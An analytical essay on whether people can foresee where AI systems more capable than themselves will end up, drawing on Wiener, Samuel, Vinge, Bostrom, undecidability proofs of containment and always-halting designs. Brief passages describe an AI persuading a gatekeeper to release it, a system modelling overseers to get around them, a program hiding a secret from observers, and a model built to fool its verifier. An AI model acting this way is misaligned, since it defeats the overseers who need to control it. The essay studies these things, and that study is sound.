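# Can we foresee where an advanced AI system will end up? Bounded and unbounded outcomes

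## The argument that control requires foresight

Researchers in artificial intelligence have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether people can control a machine more capable than themselves. One argument is that control requires prediction. To keep a system's results acceptable, its designers must know something about where it will end up, and they may have no way to find out if the system is more capable than they are. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), published an early version of this argument in 1960. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, published a refutation four months later. Much of the disagreement depends on whether someone wants to predict the steps a system will take, the condition of the world those steps lead to, or the most harm they could cause.

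### A thermostat, a chess program and an open-ended goal

A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in an essay for a volume on Wiener's legacy, explains purpose in general in a similar way, as control guided by the gap between the current state of the world and a goal state. An owner who knows the weather and the insulation can roughly predict the thermostat's path, meaning the sequence of steps it takes in switching the heating on and off. The end state, meaning the condition of the world those steps lead to, is even easier to predict, because the room will end up near 20 degrees. If someone opens a window, the temperature drops and later returns, which makes 20 degrees an attractor, a state towards which a process tends from many starting points. At worst, the switch sticks and the heating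 stays on, and the boiler's power limits the damage.

A chess program is an optimising system that selects moves because they score well on some objective. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) points out that the developers of game-playing systems such as Deep Blue and AlphaZero did not know what their programs would do on any given turn, and could predict only that they would try to win. But the rules of chess allow only a win, a loss or a draw, so the worst outcome for an opponent is losing a game. For very simple games, people can also check how the program will play. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) treats a tic-tac-toe program that does not learn as fully controllable, because a person can verify its source code.

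Suppose someone tells an agent, a system that acts in the world on its own, to "make the world better". Yampolskiy uses this phrase as an example of a goal that designers know only in abstract terms. He adds that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them have bad side effects. The instruction doesn't define "better", so the end state depends on how the agent's objective defines it. No set of rules lists the possible results, and the instruction doesn't limit how large the loss could be.

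Capability is only part of the difference between the chess program and the agent. A modern chess program plays far better than its designers, but this worries nobody because the rules limit both the possible results and the possible losses. An agent with a vague instruction and the freedom to act anywhere in the world might be hard to foresee even if it were not very capable. Yampolskiy quotes a passage on this point from Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment: a program less competent overall than a human could still follow unpredictable strategies if it searched a part of a rich domain that people handle badly.

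### What "bounded" can mean

The target set, T, contains the end states that the people responsible for a system would accept. The set R contains the end states that the system may reach. Control in the fullest sense means that every state in R is also in T.

In the sense that matters most here, an outcome is bounded if someone can name in advance, with reasons, a limited set B that contains all of R. It is unbounded if nobody can justify any limit beyond those physics imposes. People who ask whether a system's behaviour is "bounded" may mean one of several weaker properties. A bounded outcome can still be bad, as with a bomb on a timer, where the people standing next to it would accept none of the end states in B.

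A bounded loss is a guarantee that L(s) ≤ c for every end state s in R, where L(s) is the harm in s and c is an amount stated beforehand. This guarantee can hold even when R is almost entirely unknown. Someone who buys shares in a limited company may have no idea what the company will do, but can lose no more than the price of the shares. Conversely, knowing every possible end state does not rule out a large loss. A person who stakes a house on a coin toss knows that there are exactly two end states, but can still be ruined.

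"Bounded" may also describe a process that is certain to stop. Stopping has little to do with the other two properties. A program that launches a missile can stop within a second and still cause great damage, while a thermostat can run for years and keep a room near 20 degrees. For a system that never stops, "end state" has to mean the condition it settles into. The best-known impossibility result in computing concerns whether programs stop, so drawing conclusions from it about end states or losses requires a further argument.

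Abstract foresight means knowing the kind of end state a system will reach without knowing its steps or details. A chess player who expects to lose to a stronger program has this kind of foresight. The main question below is whether designers can have it about an agent that acts in the open world.

### The argument in premises

With these terms the argument takes four steps.

1. To control an optimising system is to keep its outcomes inside the target set, whether by design beforehand or by correction while it runs.
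2. If nobody can correct the system once it runs, its designers need a justified belief, before they start it, that its end state will fall inside the target set.
3. Designers cannot have such a belief about a system more capable than they are.
4. Therefore people cannot control systems more capable than themselves.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises as stated, because premise 2 covers only systems that nobody can correct, while the conclusion covers all systems more capable than people. The argument needs a further premise, that correction is unavailable for such systems or fails with them. That premise is as much about engineering and reaction times as about prediction, and a person can reject it while accepting premise 3.

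The vocabulary of target sets comes from an essay that Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They argue that all AI safety research, described abstractly, tries to build systems whose outcomes belong to some target set, which can be chosen freely. If the set contains every outcome in which humanity survives, success means minimally safe AI. If it contains only outcomes in which the system does not lie to its operators, success means truthful AI. In every case, someone has to work out whether running the system leads to an outcome in the set. They call finding methods for this the prediction problem, and they consider it more basic than the alignment problem, which is to build AI systems whose values match those of people. They reason that knowing a system has the right values already involves knowing what kinds of states it will work towards.

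One objection is that knowing a system's utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that its choices tend to maximise, could replace predicting its individual outputs. Nobody needs to predict the next move of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, because it is enough to know that the move will bring the program closer to winning. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that safety does not require predicting every output, which would defeat the purpose of having the system, but they question how we could know the utility function. If it merely summarises what the system tends to do, as when "rabbits desire carrots" means only that they tend to eat them, then we must know the behaviour first, and the appeal to goals is circular. If the system instead acquires its utility function in training, good performance does not reveal it. A robot that has become good at finding a red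 square in a labyrinth may turn out to favour red ground, and may start painting the floor once someone gives it red paint. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that a utility function written by hand would solve the prediction problem, but they think hand-written functions of the required kind are a fantasy for systems that learn by reducing an error score.

The charge of circularity seems hasty, because predicting the next rabbit from the rabbits one has seen is not circular. Such induction fails when past observations do not cover the conditions that matter, as would be the case for a system that has never before been in a position to do serious harm. The concession about hand-written goals is also a large one, because it implies that the obstacle to abstract foresight is ignorance of the goal, not intelligence itself. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue separately that intelligence itself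 defeats prediction, starting from the idea that no intelligent system can know for certain in advance the result of its own deliberation.

A good deal also hangs on the word "justified". Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues observe in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of absolute safety. Nobody can prove that opening an application on a phone will not set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear war. People use their phones every day all the same, and their confidence is reasonable for practical purposes. (The paper goes on to warn that machine learning makes it harder to rely on such assumptions about a superintelligent system.)

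If a justified belief requires proof, ordinary software fails premise 2, and hardly anything would count as under control. If well-founded confidence is enough, premise 2 is sensible, but premise 3 becomes an empirical claim that a theorem about the worst case will not establish. The argument fails if it uses the strict standard in one premise and the loose standard in the other. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take a middle course, allowing that probabilistic prediction may be possible. But because the stakes are so high, they ask for methods whose errors provably stay within a set margin, and they know of none. Yampolskiy is stricter, and holds that where human extinction is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". In a paper the previous year he was milder, concluding that perfectly safe AI is impossible but that people can still strive for safer AI, since they can make some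 predictions about the systems they design.

### Surprise, speed and the exchange between Wiener and Samuel

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) that machines often took him by surprise, mostly because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect of them. This is a modest point, since more careful calculation would have removed the surprise. He also thought that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it but might still predict its behaviour to some extent, which is close to what abstract foresight means. Turing presented his views on machine intelligence as conjecture and, as Burden et al. (2023) recall in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, admitted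 that he had no very convincing positive arguments for them.

In the same year, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) described in *Scientific American* how a chess machine might defeat its own designer, who could then change the program to weaken its play. Here the loss of foresight does no harm, because a person can still correct the machine. Shannon said the machine's chief weakness was that it could not learn from its mistakes, which the machines that alarmed Wiener ten years later could do.

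Wiener had been uneasy about machines that learn since at least 1949. In an essay he drafted that year for *The New York Times*, part of which Vice has reprinted, he wrote that "every degree of independence we give the machine is a degree of possible defiance". He made the case more fully in a lecture in December 1959, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). There he argued against the common view that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. He also rejected the inference he thought people drew from this view, that a machine must always stay open to human interference.

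Wiener offered IBM's checkers program as evidence against this view. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up numerical weights for factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then plays the move with the highest total. The learning version periodically stops and works out from past games which weighting would have corresponded best to winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer. Wiener conceded that the list of factors stayed fixed, but the tactics and even the weighting of the strategy could be unforeseen. To this extent, he argued, the machine had escaped its maker's "completely effective control".

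Wiener's argument against the inference rests on speed and does not require machines to be more intelligent than people. He allowed that people may sooner or later understand the elements of any machine's behaviour, but they may do so long after the machine has finished. A driver who reacts too slowly to what he sees hits the wall even if his brakes are sound. Wiener argued that human action works by feedback, and that the power to change a machine's course is useless to someone who lacks the information he needs to know when to use it. He compared the case to locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles may be sound but the patient falls over because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

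These examples lead to the sentence that later writers quote most. In it, Wiener warns that if people use a mechanical agency "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. He asks for certainty about the purpose, not knowledge of the machine's path, and only where correction has failed. His gravest example is a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war from war games, since nobody could train it on real ones. If the rules for winning the game are a poor proxy objective (a measurable stand-in for what the designers actually want), the machine may win on points even though the nation does not survive.

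Some accounts of Wiener's essay leave out the condition. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, summarises his warning as being about whether the purpose put into the machine matches human preferences. The historian Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, emphasises the other half of the warning, that machines had become so fast and their actions so irrevocable that people might not know when to turn them off until it was too late. Hong's reading is closer to premise 2 and leaves more room for a remedy.

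Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the passage, and Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* prints the sentence with the words "Wiener to the contrary" included. Samuel held that a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from these by rules the programmer has specified.

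Samuel's reply establishes less than he wanted. In the paper that reported the checkers work, he wrote that the program could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who wrote it, starting from the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of parameters whose correct signs and relative weights were unknown. Every later weight followed from what he had put in, but he could not have written the weights down beforehand. Theorems follow from axioms in the same way, and mathematicians still have to find them. Samuel was right about where the machine's behaviour came from, but Wiener's point was about what its maker could foresee in time to act, and their shared belief in determinism does not settle that. Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions even partly supports Wiener's point, since a programmer who specifies a goal and the rules for deriving sub-goals may never have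 considered the sub-goals.

Samuel did not change his mind. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he wrote that artificial intelligence was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), his comments on a 1952 paper by Wiener, he called the fears of Wiener's last years an almost paranoid obsession that events had shown to be largely unjustified. His evidence came from computers that people could switch off at leisure, so it is weak evidence about a machine that meets Wiener's condition. In the same comments, Samuel explained that Wiener had been complacent in 1952, partly because he believed computers would always be severely limited, and that he had mistaken some difficult tasks for impossible ones. This is awkward for anyone who forecasts in this field. In another draft, Samuel supposed that Wiener would have worried much more had he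 envisioned the then-recent advances.

### Vinge's horizon and Bostrom's attractors

Burden et al. trace the idea of an "intelligence explosion" to the statistician I. J. Good, writing in the mid-1960s. Good reasoned that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines, so it could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge drew on this idea in a 1993 essay, arguing that prediction fails once such machines appear. As evidence, he cited science fiction writers who had tried to extrapolate technology in detail. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Vinge wrote that these writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future" and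 that their most diligent efforts ended in the unknowable.

This is a much larger claim than Wiener's. Wiener doubted that people could follow a machine's reasoning in time, whereas Vinge's horizon takes in the condition of the whole world afterwards. The evidence does not reach so far. A novelist needs particular characters and events, so a novelist's failure is in the first place a failure to predict the path. (The claim that now bears the name of Vinge's principle, that one cannot predict exactly what an agent smarter than oneself will do, concerns only the path.)

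The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar objection in 1998, in a comment that Yampolskiy reproduces at length. He thought some things beyond the horizon were fairly predictable. A superintelligence would probably send a wave of colonisation into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and if several independent agents competed, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. His most interesting suggestion was that the values of agents with very advanced technology determine what the world will look like, because such agents can make the world conform to those values. Each plausible value therefore defines an attractor, the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. The creators of the first superintelligence can influence its values, and there are only so many values they could plausibly have. Bostrom concluded that one could list a fairly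 small number of hypotheses and expect the world to settle into one of the corresponding states.

In the terms set out above, Bostrom claimed that the outcome is bounded, but he offered no bound on the loss. An attractor built around a value that most people reject would still be on his list, and matter throughout the colonised region would end up arranged to suit that value. The list also depends on the makers' values passing into the machine, and the robot with the red paint shows how that can fail. Bostrom's later orthogonality thesis makes the list longer. As Burden et al. describe it, the thesis holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, including goals that no human has ever held.

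The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, defended a weaker form of predictability. He thought that predictions about a world with dominant AI might be far less reliable than present ones, but that people could at least rule out some possibilities, for instance by appeal to the laws of physics. He is surely right, but an outcome limited only by physics is in effect unbounded, since the remaining possibilities include human extinction as well as everything the AI's designers might hope for.

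### Four positions

The evidence has to decide between four positions, which meet the argument at different places.

1. Nobody can foresee the end state. This is Vinge's view, and it accepts premise 3 in full. Impossibility proofs would support it if they covered kinds of end state as well as exact steps. A record of successful forecasts about systems more capable than the forecasters would count against it.
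2. People can foresee the end state if they know the goal. Bostrom took this view in 1998, and the reply about AlphaGo relies on it. Premise 3 is then false wherever designers know what a system is optimising for, and the difficulty moves to finding out what goal a trained system actually has.
3. People can foresee the end state, and for most goals it is bad. The reason usually given is that very different final goals share convergent sub-goals, intermediate aims such as acquiring resources. Designers would then have a justified belief about where the system will end up, namely outside the target set. Premise 3 fails, and the pessimistic conclusion survives on other grounds.
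4. Foresight is unnecessary if correction works. Shannon's annoyed designer is in this position, and Wiener's condition leaves room for it. Premise 3 may be true and do no harm, provided that people notice a departure from the target set while they still have the means to reverse it.

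## Proofs that prediction is impossible, and what they rule out

If a theorem showed that nobody can foresee where a system more capable than its designers will end up, premise 3 would need no further evidence. Several writers have offered proofs that seem to support this. Some show that people cannot predict every action of such a system, some that no single method works for every program, and some that nobody can predict certain things with certainty. The exact wording of each result matters because designers could accept all of these limits if they could still form a well-founded belief that one particular system will end up in the target set.

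### Predicting every move

According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making the same moves. Programmers who build a superhuman chess program therefore cannot predict its exact moves, at least without a machine to help them.

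The restriction to complicated domains matters because a person who has fully worked out tic-tac-toe knows as much about the game as any opponent could. The phrase about machine help matters too. A reader of the Arbital page objects that someone could find Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its computations on paper. The reader admits that this would take far too long, but a second computer running a copy of the program could do it in good time. Copying works for chess because the program needs little more than the position on the board. A copy of an agent that acts in the open world would need to receive everything the original will see, including people's reactions to its actions, and its designers would have to predict those first.

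In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy turns the principle into a short proof by contradiction.

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence, so the supposition is false.

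Step 3 is plausible only if the person can predict every decision. A beginner at chess can predict that a grandmaster with one legal move will play it, and that she will usually recapture after losing a piece, without being a grandmaster. But if the proof supposes that a person can predict every decision, refuting that supposition shows only that there is at least one decision the person cannot predict. The person might still predict 999 decisions in every 1,000, and the proof doesn't show whether the remaining one matters more than the others.

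People can also predict a decision without having the skill that went into it. A bettor who gets nine rulings in ten right from a judge's past record need not know much law. A safety team might learn in the same way how a system tends to decide, although it could not reach decisions of the same quality itself. (Whether the record covers the cases that matter is a separate problem.)

Yampolskiy does not claim that intelligent systems are unpredictable in every respect. He writes that better-than-random statistical analysis remains possible, and that people can typically predict the overall behaviour of an intelligent system without knowing its intermediate steps, much as they predict common physical processes without following each atom. He suggests measuring unpredictability as Bayesian surprise, the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after an event. As a rule of thumb, he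 takes surprise to grow with the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. This fits a chess program's moves but not its results, since a wider gap makes the winner easier to name. (Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty.)

Not knowing which moves an agent will make can still spoil a forecast of the end state if it leads us to overlook whole kinds of outcome. Yampolskiy borrows the idea of strong cognitive uncontainability from Arbital. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it knows facts that people do not, and can use them to win by means that people could not have invented and would not understand if they glimpsed them in advance. Someone who lists the possible end states of such an agent may leave out the one it reaches. This cannot happen in chess, because the rules specify all the possible outcomes.

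The case for strong uncontainability is inductive. Human psychology is complicated, and many known ways of exploiting it came as a surprise. People in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both were the same species. By contrast, chemists know the rules of their domain well enough to be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. How tightly designers can bound an outcome therefore depends on how well they understand the domain the system acts in, and Yampolskiy's proof does not address this.

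### Deciding for every program

Proofs from the theory of computation start from the fact that every run of a program either stops or goes on forever. They don't rely on one party being smarter than another. A program that counts down from ten stops. Another program might search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Knowing whether this program stops requires knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742. The halting problem is to find one procedure that correctly determines, for every program and every input, whether the program stops. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proved independently in the 1930s that no such procedure exists.

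The modern proof starts by supposing that a program H can take the text of any program p and any input x, and always report correctly whether p stops on x. We could then use H to write a second program, D. Given the text of p, D runs H to check whether p stops when given its own text as input. If H reports that p stops, D loops for ever, and if H reports that p runs for ever, D stops. When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H reports about it. H is therefore wrong about D, so H cannot exist. Computer scientists call the question of whether a program stops undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly for every case.

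Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples whether a program ever outputs the letter X and whether an agent ever takes an action outside its safe set. The paper also adapts the program D to AI. For any verifier meant to recognise aligned models, it describes a model that runs a copy of the verifier on the model's own code. The model produces a misaligned output for some input if the verifier approves it, and behaves well if the verifier rejects it.

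The 2021 journal version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* applies the same reasoning to harm. Alfonseca and his co-authors suppose that a function Harm(R, D) reports, for any program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. They then construct a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T with an input I, runs T on I, and afterwards runs a routine called HarmHumans. T runs in isolation and cannot hurt anyone, so HaltHarm harms humans exactly when T stops:

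Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T stops on I.

A working Harm function would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A containment system would have to use Harm before allowing a program to run, so no algorithm can solve containment in general either. To connect this with superintelligence, the paper assumes that a superintelligent system must be able to simulate any program, that its input must be as complex as the state of the world, and that its programming language must contain at least one operation that harms humans.

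The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it allows correct answers about particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this, writing that no single algorithm solves every instance of the containment problem and that the best case in practice is an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero. In his 2020 paper on controllability, Yampolskiy also acknowledges that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

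*Superintelligence cannot be contained* includes an example that shows how particular cases can be settled even when the general problem is undecidable. Among simple machines with n internal states that start on a blank tape and eventually stop, the one that leaves the most symbols on the tape is called a busy beaver. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers for every n. When the paper appeared, mathematicians had identified them only for n below 5. The best five-state candidate, found in 1989, ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved whether about 40 other machines would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine that stops runs for longer. The general problem remains undecidable, and the complexity of any method that decides the question for a given n must grow without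 limit as n grows. This is a reason to doubt that very large systems can be inspected one at a time.

The distinction between arbitrary and particular programs is the main point of *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum credit the reply to Jaime Sevilla and John Burden. The reply's example is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, which is quite predictable. Nobody has a procedure that proves or refutes every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point about calculators. A program can be designed so that it behaves like a calculator only if some other program stops, so no general test can identify which programs behave like calculators, but people still build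 reliable ones.

For any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some programs never stop even though the axioms can't prove it. A designer might therefore meet a particular system that is safe but that nobody can prove safe. CSER holds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That seems right for code that engineers write by hand, but less clearly so for a trained neural network, because nobody designed its inner workings to be easy to verify.

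Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that a superintelligent system could belong to a class of programs that people can check. Formal verification, or mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works for restricted classes of programs such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change needs a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. CSER replies that the problems people care about are not arbitrary, so an AI could surpass people at all of them without running arbitrary subroutines. It adds that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, and we would hardly call people "unpredictable in principle" for that reason. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less reassured, citing a 2023 result by Dale Schuurmans that large language models with added memory can already simulate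 any program. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to call a system safe.

The ability to run any program is not enough to make an outcome unbounded. Imagine a computer that can run any program but whose only connection to the world is a lamp. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will switch the lamp on, but we know the lamp will end up either on or off. The proof about harm needs the HarmHumans operation, which this computer lacks. Most useful AI systems communicate with people, and whether a text channel is more like the lamp or more like HarmHumans is a question about human psychology. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) offers a little evidence. It describes five role-playing experiments in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, using only a chat interface, tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to let him out, succeeding in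 three.

Fox, a physicist, also disputes how widely Rice's theorem applies. It covers only what a program outputs for each input, whereas many traits that people want in a machine depend on how it computes. For instance, anyone can check whether a machine has exactly seven internal states by counting them. Alfonseca and his co-authors had used Rice's theorem to argue that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. Fox answers that intelligence depends partly on speed, which the theorem does not cover. He suggests that if ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each query, the delay would plausibly have affected how intelligent people thought it was, even if the answers were impressive. Containment may also depend on how a program computes, since a program could write a secret in its memory, where an observer might read it, and erase it before giving a harmless output.

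Fox concludes that the decidability of containment in this wider sense is still an open question, though he suspects it is undecidable. He grants that the original result holds if containment concerns only outputs. His objection removes one argument for undecidability but does not make any system easier to check.

### Predicting with certainty

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that computability theory doesn't rule out predictions about particular systems. They try to rule them out with a two-premise argument about deliberation, the weighing of reasons for and against an action or a belief.

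1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a safety-prediction algorithm exists for a sufficiently intelligent agent, the agent can use it to predict with certainty the results of those deliberations that make it more or less likely to leave the target set.

It follows that no such algorithm exists. Three further claims support premise 2: a prediction algorithm for an AI system would reveal how the relevant deliberations turn out, a sufficiently intelligent agent can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself, and a safety-prediction algorithm must be simpler than the system it applies to.

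The reasoning partly resembles the proof about H and D, since an agent that can look up a forecast of its own choice can act against it. But Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that they have no argument from first principles for premise 1. They rely on the intuition that one has to go through the reasons to find out where they lead. This is consistent with determinism. An outsider who knew enough about someone's brain might predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner. But the calculation would take far more work than the choice, so the diner could not use it to learn the answer early.

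Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that the argument fails if "with high probability" replaces "certainty", because people predict their own behavior with high probability all the time. Someone can be fairly confident, without thinking it over, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. The argument therefore counts against provably safe AI but has no bearing on probabilistic forecasts.

They also cast doubt on probabilistic forecasts. They cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem, published in 1970, which they take to mean that any controller must have the same structure as the system it controls. A controller for an AI would then be as complex as the AI and might need a controller of its own. But a thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees without containing anything that corresponds to the movements of the air, because it regulates one quantity and ignores the rest.

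The claim that the predictor must be simpler than the system is also doubtful. Testing a program on every possible input takes far more computing than running it once, and no one would call such a test intelligent. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that a "stupid but complex" predictor is conceivable, but they consider it purely stipulative. They also discuss building an agent that cannot run its own safety algorithm or read its own source code, but reject this as ad hoc because nobody knows how to make an agent that learns flexibly but cannot learn to do a few fairly simple things.

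Another problem with the self-prediction argument is that a safety prediction need not reveal what the agent will do. A chess player knows before she starts thinking that she will make a legal move, but she still has to decide which one. Similarly, if an algorithm showed that every option open to an agent leads to an acceptable end state, the agent would learn nothing about which option it will choose. The argument therefore applies only when the agent has an unacceptable option and safety depends on the agent deciding against it.

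The philosopher Karl Popper used a similar idea against theories of historical destiny in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Mises Wire, an online magazine, sets out his argument in three steps: the growth of human knowledge influences the course of history, nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow, and therefore nobody can predict the course of history. Popper based the second step on the claim that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

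If this is right about people, it should apply even more to a world in which machines make discoveries faster than people do. But the conclusion is about the particular course of history. Popper also held that scientific laws can rule out some events even though they cannot narrow the possibilities down to one, and a bound only has to rule events out. Engineers do not need to know anything about the next century's discoveries to be sure that nobody will build a perpetual-motion machine.

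David Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) proves the most general limit of this kind. It gives a single mathematical description of all physical devices that observe, remember or predict, which Wolpert calls inference devices. His results hold whatever the laws of physics turn out to be. They establish, in a limited sense, that even in a universe without chaos or quantum effects, Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong to claim that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error. As a simple illustration, if a machine that can answer only "yes" or "no" is asked "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?", neither answer is correct.

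Wolpert's later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), presents a theorem that every inference device has some function it cannot infer, though another device may be able to. A further theorem is that no two distinguishable devices (roughly, devices that people can set up independently of each other) can each infer the other. Applied to people and an AI, this means that they cannot both infallibly predict what the other will do. One may still be able to predict the other, and the predictor need not be the more intelligent party. The theorem would matter most for a system that models its overseers in order to get around them, because if its model of them were infallible, their model of it could not be.

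### Systems that always stop

The halting problem arises because programs can run forever, so one way to avoid it is to build systems that always stop. Melo and colleagues begin with a feed-forward neural network, which performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations. They assume that every input is L bits long and that a judge function J(i, o) returns 1 if output o is acceptable for input i and 0 otherwise. A checker can run the network on all 2^L possible inputs, apply J to each result, and declare the network aligned if J always returns 1. The checker always finishes with the right answer because every run stops and the number of inputs is finite.

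For inputs of L bits, the checker needs 2^L runs. That is only 256 runs for L = 8, but a message of 40 characters at eight bits each has L = 320, which requires about 2 × 10^96 runs, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. In practice, the checker would not finish before the end of the universe for inputs of that length, so Melo and colleagues call the problem "decidable, though intractable". They suggest, among other things, reducing the work by examining whole regions of inputs across which the network behaves linearly.

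Their other suggestion does not require verifying the network. The system runs the judge function J on each output and replaces any output that J rejects with a dummy output that J accepts. This keeps the output within limits without predicting it. However, it controls only the output, and the end state depends on what the world does with that output. If J could determine where a page of advice would lead, the prediction problem would already be solved. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining J.

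Putting the network in a loop removes the guarantee that the computation will end. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each step is sure to end, but the model continues until it produces an end marker, which it might never do. Developers therefore set a maximum length. Some methods for improving reasoning deliberately lengthen the text by preventing the model from stopping when it otherwise would and adding the word "Wait". An agent runs the model in a further loop of acting and observing the result, and this loop may have no limit. If the agent never stops, there may be no final output for the judge function to assess.

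Melo and colleagues propose restoring the guarantee with a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. No input can then move the system out of that state. Ideally the final states would be few enough, perhaps about 2^5, for human specialists to examine each one.

Melo and colleagues also write that making halting decidable makes other properties decidable, including alignment. This is true only if the inputs are limited as well. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs another program for n steps, and prints a warning if that program has stopped by then. The first program always stops, but finding out whether any n makes it print the warning requires solving the halting problem for the second. If an agent is limited to k steps and at most L bits of input at each step, it has up to 2^(kL) possible input histories. Checking its alignment is then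 possible in principle, but any limit high enough for useful work makes the check even less feasible. Melo and colleagues also stress that a system whose alignment is decidable may still be misaligned.

### Asking for less detail

Large systems can't be checked exhaustively, but a designer who needs only an abstract prediction may not have to follow every detail. The clearest mathematical evidence for this comes from cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At each step, every cell takes a new value based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most of the complex ones are computationally irreducible, meaning that finding the automaton's state after a million steps requires running all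 million steps or doing an equivalent amount of work. Yampolskiy lists irreducibility, along with Rice's theorem, among the impossibility results that bear on predicting AI.

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested what happens when one asks for less detail. They grouped each N neighbouring cells into a block and replaced the block with a single value, using a projection P that throws information away. The coarse description succeeds if some rule g reproduces it exactly. If f is the original rule and a is the initial row, this means that

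P(f^(Nt)(a)) = g^t(P(a)) for every initial row a and every number of steps t.

Running the original automaton for Nt steps and then discarding detail (the left side) must give the same result as discarding the detail first and then running g for t steps (the right side).

They found a coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules, but not for the other 16, and do not know whether more computing power would have helped. Rule 146, one of the 240, produces patterns that look random. But if we group its cells in threes and write 1 only for a block of three 1s, the blocks follow rule 128, under which any region of 1s that borders on 0s shrinks at a steady rate. We can therefore predict what happens to the blocks without following the small-scale detail.

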